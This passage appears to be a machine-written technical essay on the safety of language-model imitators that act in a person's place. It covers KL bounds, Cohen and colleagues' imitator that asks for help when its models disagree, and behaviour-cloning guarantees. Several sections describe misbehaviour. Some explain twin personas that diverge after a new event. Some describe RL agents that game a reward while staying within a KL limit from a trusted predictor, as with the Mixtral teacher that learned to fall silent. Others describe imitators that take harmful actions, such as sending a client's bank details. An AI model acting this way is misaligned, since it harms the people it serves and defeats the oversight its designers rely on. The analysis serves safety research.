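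A finite sample can also miss rare but very large losses. Mixing in a 1% uniform guess over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens limits the loss to 15.4 nats per token. Even then, Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only this limit, requires about 36,000 independent texts to show with 95% confidence that the true average loss is at most 0.1 nats per token above the measured average. A few dozen held-out letters can reveal a bad imitator and help to choose between two candidates, but they are too few to certify that an imitator is good.

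### Mixing in a model of the person

One could also raise the person's weight before training. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) studies networks that learn to imitate an expert algorithm from recorded trajectories. Its guarantee depends on a ratio between the expert's behaviour and the recorded behaviour, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the length of the interaction. As a remedy, the paper suggests adding some of the expert's own trajectories to the training data. If a tenth of the training sequences came from the demonstrator, our limit on the second part would be only 11 nats for ε = 1, but very few people write enough to supply a tenth of a training corpus.

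A designer can get a similar effect by combining predictors after training. Fit a model m to the person's demonstrations, choose a weight λ, and define

q′(x) = λ m(x) + (1 − λ) q(x)

The first step of the dominance argument gives q′(x) ≥ λ m(x), and therefore

D(μ‖q′) ≤ ln(1/λ) + D(μ‖m)

This bound has the same form as the one for a missing person, with m in place of the nearest persona. But here the designer chose λ and can compute both m and q, so the inequality holds exactly for the predictor in use. It doesn't contain w or ε. With λ = 1/2 and a model that loses 0.005 nats per token against the person, the bound over 10,000 tokens is 0.69 + 50 = 50.7 nats.

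The same argument applied to q shows that the combination loses at most 0.69 nats more than the original network would. This matters when the conversation moves to subjects the demonstrations don't cover, where m may predict poorly.

These bounds require the program to mix whole sequences, which means updating the two weights by Bayes' rule after every token. Averaging the two predictions equally at every step could lose up to 0.69 nats per token against m, or about 6,900 nats over 10,000 tokens.

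The designer could split half the weight equally among sixteen versions of m, fitted with different settings, instead of choosing one. Each version would then have a weight of 1/32, so the first term would be about 3.5 nats for whichever version turned out best.

The fitted model's own error, D(μ‖m), remains unknown. It can grow with every token, whereas the bound for an exact mixture that contains the person stays at 13.9 nats regardless of the number of tokens. If the error grows by 0.005 nats per token, the explicit bound is lower than the exact-mixture bound for only about the first 2,600 tokens. The designer also has to judge the fit of m on text not used to fit it.

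The pretrained network is still useful as the starting point for m. A copy fine-tuned on the demonstrations keeps much of what the original learned about how people write, and the bound holds regardless of the person's weight in the original.

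## From predicting a person to acting in their place

The bounds so far apply only when the predictor reads what the demonstrator did. An imitator that answers the electrician's emails for a month instead reads emails it wrote itself. If it makes an unusual promise on Monday, on Tuesday it has to continue a correspondence that the electrician would never have started.

### When the imitator reads its own output

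*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes how sequence models err on such histories by treating their own actions as evidence about facts that the person knew. In the paper's simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records that omit the prize's location learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model imitates the expert, it opens a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the real chance is one half.

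The electrician's messages could lead to the same error. If he writes "the power is off" only after checking the fuse box, the sentence is reliable evidence that the power is off wherever it appears in his messages. An imitator that writes it without checking will continue as if the power were off.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a player of five slot machines. One machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and picks it 60% of the time. From these figures, we calculate that when the model plays a machine and wins nothing, it doubles the odds that this machine is better than any given rival, because its own choice counts as six-to-one evidence for the machine and the loss as only three-to-one evidence against. In two of three twenty-round runs, the model settled on a wrong machine. In three other runs, it learned only from the payouts,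 not from its own choices, and moved towards the best machine each time.

The error disappears if the visible history contains everything the person acted on. Otherwise, the designer can train the model to avoid it by letting the model act and asking the person at each step what they would have done. Recordings alone are not enough for this, because once the model's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

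### The chance of doing what the person never does

Even when nothing is hidden, the imitator may act as the wrong person. Let B be something the demonstrator never does, such as sending a client's bank details to a stranger. Suppose the imitator draws each action from the mixture and updates the weights on its own actions. This is equivalent to drawing one persona at the start and letting that persona act throughout. By dominance, the imitator avoids B with at least w times the probability that the person avoids it, which is one. We therefore get

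P(imitator does B) ≤ 1 − w

This limit cannot be tightened, because if every other persona always does B, the imitator does B with probability exactly 1 − w. With a weight of 2⁻²⁰, the imitator could do B with probability 99.9999%, even though its total excess log loss as a predictor would be at most 13.9 nats.

After demonstrations h, the same argument gives 1 − w(h), where w(h) is the posterior weight. The two kinds of guarantee depend on it very differently:

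| Posterior weight | Bound on future excess log loss (nats) | Limit on the probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻²⁰ | 13.9 | 99.9999% |
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1% |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

A posterior weight of one half on a person is excellent for predicting them, but acting in their place with that weight leaves an even chance of disaster. For acting, the prior weight matters only because it affects how many demonstrations are needed to reach a high posterior weight. Two people with prior weights of 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻²⁰⁰ give the same limit on B once both have a posterior weight of 0.99.

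Suppose a predictor's total KL divergence from the person over the whole future is known to be at most D nats. If the environment responds to the imitator's actions as it would to the person's, Pinsker's inequality implies that the imitator's probability of any event exceeds the person's by at most √(D/2). This guarantees an excess of at most one percentage point only if D is at most 0.0002 nats. The explicit bound for a model fitted to the person's writing is 50.7 nats, which gives practically no protection against B.

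Ortega and colleagues recommend that an imitator not treat its own actions as evidence, but here that makes it draw a new persona at every step. An imitator that does update on its own actions stays with the persona it started with. Suppose the person has a posterior weight of 0.99 and never does B, while everyone else always does B. The imitator that updates on its own actions has a 1% chance of ever doing B. The one that doesn't has a 1% chance at each step, so its chance of doing B at least once in a hundred steps is 63%.

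### Personas that differ only later

Demonstrations can't rule out a persona that has so far behaved exactly as the demonstrator did. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that Solomonoff's mixture always contains such personas. For each component, the paper constructs a twin that behaves identically until some new event occurs and then pursues a different goal. If the event and the goal are simple to describe, the twin's program is only slightly longer, so its weight is only slightly lower.

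Suppose the extra instructions take ten bits. The demonstrator's twin then has at least 1/1,024 of the demonstrator's weight, and this ratio stays the same until the event occurs. Until then, the demonstrator's posterior weight can't exceed 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%, however many demonstrations the imitator sees. Simple events that have never happened before keep occurring, so waiting for this one to appear in the demonstrations doesn't solve the problem. The complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

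A mixture learned from human writing might give such twins much less weight than Solomonoff's mixture does, but ordinary people can also behave alike for a long time and then diverge. For example, two bookkeepers may keep identical accounts for years, until each handles a large sum unobserved and only one of them steals it.

The twins become more dangerous when another program uses the imitator as a safety constraint. Reinforcement learning for language models commonly rewards good results and penalises KL divergence from a trusted predictor. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that, after a new event, an agent can pursue its reward almost perfectly while diverging from the predictor by little more than the twin's extra description length. Training for reward steers the agent towards behaviour that the imitator gives a small probability because its data don't rule that behaviour out.

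They tested for this effect with the base model Mixtral-8x7B as the predictor. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and received a reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Its total divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 or 20 nats over a transcript of 256 tokens. With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the beginning, and staying silent after that added little.

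A limit of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, Mixtral gives this inhuman behaviour a higher probability than its frequency in the training data. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the unmodified Mixtral teacher over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. A program that only samples from Mixtral would rarely fall silent in this way, so the experiment is evidence more about imitators under optimisation pressure than about ordinary imitation.

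### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* uses the personas differently. At each step, Cohen and colleagues have it do the following:

1. Update the weight of every demonstrator model by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. Rank the models by posterior weight and form a "top set". A model belongs to it if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
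3. For each possible action, find the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it.
4. Take each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose three models have posterior weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and α is 0.05. The second model has 8.2% of the combined weight of the first two, so it is kept. The third has 2% of the total, so it is excluded. The imitator can reply to a message, wait, or delete a file. The first model gives these actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the second gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The lower of the two probabilities for each action is 0.5, 0.3 and 0, so the imitator replies 50% of the time, waits 30% of the time and asks for help the remaining 20%. It never deletes the file on its own. If the third model always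 deletes the file, an imitator that sampled from the posterior-weighted mixture of all three models would delete it 2.8% of the time.

As long as the demonstrator's own model is in the top set, the minimum can't exceed the person's true probability for any action, so the imitator will never choose B on its own if the person never does. The imitator also avoids the error that Ortega and colleagues describe, because it doesn't treat its own actions as evidence and the demonstrator in this setting has no private information. It doesn't need to draw a new persona at each step to do this, since it takes each action only with the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns to it.

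Two theorems describe how well this works. Both assume realisability with a finite or countable list of models, but they allow any environment, including one that never restarts after a mistake. Theorem 2 concerns the top set:

P(the demonstrator's model is always in the top set) ≥ 1 − α/w

Theorem 1 limits the requests for help. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

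E[ θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + … ] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

A bound on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is weaker than a limit on the number of requests. For example, if the probability of asking at step t is one over the square root of t, the sum of cubes is finite, but the imitator would still ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps. The bound does force the probability of asking toward zero, since it can exceed any fixed positive level at only finitely many steps.

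Theorem 5 covers events that unfold over many steps. It requires a fair setting, in which neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action. Let b be the probability that event B occurs within t steps if the demonstrator acts the whole time. Write s for the right side of Theorem 1 and y for t²s/(27b). The theorem then states that

P(B occurs under the imitator, and the top set never loses the demonstrator) ≤ t²s / [ ln y − 3 ln ln(1 + y^(1/3)) ]³

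As b falls towards zero, so does the right side, but only through a logarithm.

### The theorems in numbers

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a small invented problem. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients by specifying four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client, each feature is a yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes twelve probabilities, so there are 3¹², or about half a million, possible demonstrators. A client who notices that the recommendations come from the wrong probabilities leaves permanently.

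With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help 486.75 ± 52.63 times in 2¹⁵ = 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client left. Clients request a restaurant on about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of the recommendations. If all the models start with equal weights, we calculate that the limit in Theorem 1 is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is far from typical behaviour. The problem is also easy, because every request reveals something about that client's probabilities and no model waits years before behaving differently.

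For our demonstrator with a weight of 2⁻²⁰, setting α to a hundredth of that weight keeps the right model in the top set with a probability of at least 99%. The limit in Theorem 1 is then about 3 × 10³¹ times the number of actions. If demonstrations first raise the weight to 0.5 and we set α to 0.005, the limit falls to about 5 × 10⁸ times the number of actions. With two actions, this means the imitator asks for help with a probability of at least one half on at most about 7.7 billion steps. Even a weight of one with α = 0.01 gives a limit of 3.6 × 10⁷ times the number of actions, because the hundredfold safety margin in α is cubed.

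Theorem 5 is even weaker in practice. With a weight of 0.5, α = 0.005, two actions and 1,000 steps, its limit is below one only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about 10⁻⁴²⁸⁰⁰.

We can derive a much more useful bound for acts the person would be unlikely to choose in any situation. Suppose that after every possible history, the person chooses B with probability at most p. While the person's model is in the top set, the imitator chooses B by itself with probability at most p, and a request for help leads to B with probability at most p. Over t steps, the probability of B is at most 2pt + α/w. With p = 10⁻⁶, t = 1,000 and α/w = 0.01, this is 1.2%. The condition is strict because it covers histories the person would never have produced, but the bound doesn't depend on the number of available actions or on how long the imitator ran before those steps.

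Errors in the estimated weight matter far more for this imitator than for a predictor. If the estimate is a thousand times too high, a designer who sets α to a hundredth of it gets α = 10w, and Theorem 2 guarantees nothing. If it is a thousand times too low, the top set is safe, but the upper bound on the number of requests for help grows by a factor of a billion. Since demonstrations give only an upper bound on a person's weight, an estimate based on them is more likely to be too high.

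### Demonstrations before deployment

Cohen and colleagues propose reducing the dependence on a tiny prior weight by having the imitator ask the demonstrator to choose the first N actions. The posterior weight after those actions then replaces the prior weight in the theorems. Demonstrations in a language model's context would serve the same purpose as those N actions.

The benefit depends on how the models disagree. If models with half the weight confidently predict one action and the rest confidently predict another, the answer nearly doubles the weight of the true model, so 19 such answers could raise a weight of 2⁻²⁰ to about one half. If instead one rival differs from the demonstrator at the first step, another at the second, and so on, each answer removes only one rival. The initial questions should therefore be ones that plausible people would answer differently, including questions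 about rare and serious situations. Fifty friendly emails about appointments may show the network a lot about the electrician's style but almost nothing about what he would do if he found a dangerous installation in a client's house.

To choose α, the designer still has to estimate the weight, which Cohen and colleagues say "would depend entirely on the exact nature of the prior". Initial demonstrations don't remove this difficulty, because the posterior weight still depends on the prior weight.

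### What a language model does not output

Cohen and colleagues' imitator needs the separate predictions of its leading models, whereas a language model outputs only an average. Suppose that in one case all the mixture's weight is on a persona who answers yes half the time, and in another it is split equally between a persona who always says yes and one who always says no. A language model that matched the mixture would give yes a probability of 50% in both cases. The imitator would answer by itself in the first case but always ask for help in the second, because the lowest probability that any leading persona gives to each answer is zero. Asking for help whenever the language model's prediction is uncertain would therefore lead to unnecessary requests when a person is simply unpredictable.

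Longer samples contain some of the missing information. If the network answers the same question twice, with the first answer in its context, the two answers will be independent in the first case and identical in the second. One could sample many continuations and treat each as the work of one persona. But it would take about 600 samples to have a 95% chance of including a given persona with a posterior weight of 0.005, and each sample shows only what its persona did once, not the persona's probabilities for the alternatives. The drift that Falck and colleagues found in generated data would make such samples even less reliable.

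An ensemble of separately trained networks gives several predictions directly. Cohen and colleagues cite experiments by Menda and colleagues (2019) in which an imitator became more robust by deferring to the demonstrator when an ensemble disagreed enough. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues consider ensembles a possible step in the right direction, but are reluctant to endorse them where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant part of the posterior. Copies of one pretrained network, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations, are especially unlikely to do so. If ten copies all give a dangerous act a probability of 0.9 because of the same gap in pretraining, the minimum across them is also 0.9.

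Several persona prompts could produce more varied predictions from a single network. A designer could write a hundred descriptions of people who might have produced the demonstrations, give each prompted version of the network a prior weight of 1/100, and update each weight by the likelihood that version assigns to the demonstrations. The weights would then be known exactly, and the top set, the minima and the leftover probability could all be computed. However, the electrician is not identical to any of the hundred prompted versions, so realisability fails and Theorem 2 doesn't apply to him. The prompts may also all omit the trait that matters, for example because the designer didn't think of it.

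In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) partly answer the question of how many rival models are enough. Their imitator follows one policy that fits the demonstrations and compares it with a small set of others that also fit, called validators. It stops at the first situation in which any validator would act differently. If K validators and one further rival are drawn at random from the same distribution, each of these K + 1 policies has the same chance of being the first to disagree with the chosen policy, so the rival is strictly first with probability at most 1/(K + 1). A game-theoretic step extends this bound to every rival, including the true expert. For a failure rate of 1%, a hundred validators are enough, whatever the length of the task or the number of candidate policies.

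This guarantee requires a list that contains the expert, although a weaker version allows for mismatch. It also requires recordings of the situations the expert met in the new setting, but not of what the expert did there. Such recordings make sense for driving, where a camera shows the road but not the steering commands. In a correspondence, each situation includes the person's earlier replies, so the recordings would amount to further demonstrations. When policies are deterministic, the method stops at a clear disagreement. For people who vary their choices, Goel and colleagues instead add up small differences between the distributions and stop when the total is too large.

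A third possibility, which doesn't require separate personas, is to ask for help in unfamiliar situations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an algorithm must either ask constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the standard online sense, both the rate of asking and the total shortfall can approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this result to agents that must also earn a high reward. Its algorithm mostly follows an ordinary learner and asks for help in unfamiliar situations. Applying this algorithm to text would require a measure of familiarity that treats a message about a gas leak as new even when its format and tone match a hundred earlier messages.

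### Bounds for imitation under log loss

Ordinary training can also give a guarantee about actions, without requests for help. The usual method, behaviour cloning, fits a policy to recordings of an expert. The classical analysis measures the policy's average error per step on the expert's histories and assumes the worst possible outcome after the first mistake, so the bound on the harm can grow with the square of the task's length.

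Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, remove most of this growth in error by minimising log loss and measuring error over whole episodes. If an expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, the imitator's history is one the expert could have produced until the imitator first makes a different choice. The probability that the two ever differ in an episode is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, so an error measured on the expert's histories does not grow when the imitator acts.

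For n recorded episodes, a list of |Π| policies that includes the expert, and a total reward per episode between 0 and R, the imitator's expected shortfall is at most

8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The length of the episode doesn't appear. If the reward is one for a conversation without B and zero otherwise, and there are 2²⁰ policies on the list, we calculate that limiting the shortfall to 1% with 95% confidence takes about 14,000 complete conversations. Much of this is slack in the general proof. If every policy on the list is deterministic, about 1,700 conversations are enough to rule out all the policies that differ from the person in 1% or more of conversations.

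People are rarely so consistent, and for an expert whose choices vary, the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. The version of the bound in Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, gives about 340,000 conversations in the same example. These results also assume that every conversation starts afresh from the same distribution as the recorded ones. They bound the average shortfall over future conversations, so they don't guarantee anything about a single long deployment in which one mistake changes everything that follows.

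The list must again contain the person. Rohatgi and colleagues study what happens when it doesn't, measuring error by the squared Hellinger distance between distributions over whole sequences. They construct cases in which the best policy on the list has an error of ε², but training on log loss selects one whose error grows in proportion to ε² times the sequence length, until its distribution barely overlaps the person's. They prove that no objective that sums per-token losses can avoid this growth in general. Another estimator avoids it but requires an optimisation that is impractical for large models. Training an imitator may therefore fail to find a persona that matches the person well over whole conversations, even if the model class contains one.

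Noise in the demonstrations also makes recordings harder to learn from. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that the designer wants to match a clean expert but can observe only a version that makes a random substitution with probability η at each step. In the worst case, the number of recordings needed then grows exponentially with the length of the task. The reason is that few long recordings are free of substitutions. At η = 1% and 1,000 steps, only about one in 23,000 is.

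If the learner acts and asks the noisy expert what they would do in each situation it reaches, the number of rounds needed grows only with the square of the length, provided the designer knows how the noise works. In experiments on modular addition and school mathematics with very noisy teachers, Sriraman and colleagues found that their version of this method clearly outperformed cloning from recordings. The result applies when the aim is to imitate the electrician on a good day, without his typing errors and lapses of attention. If the aim is to reproduce him as he is, the slips are part of μ, and the imitator should make them as often as he does.
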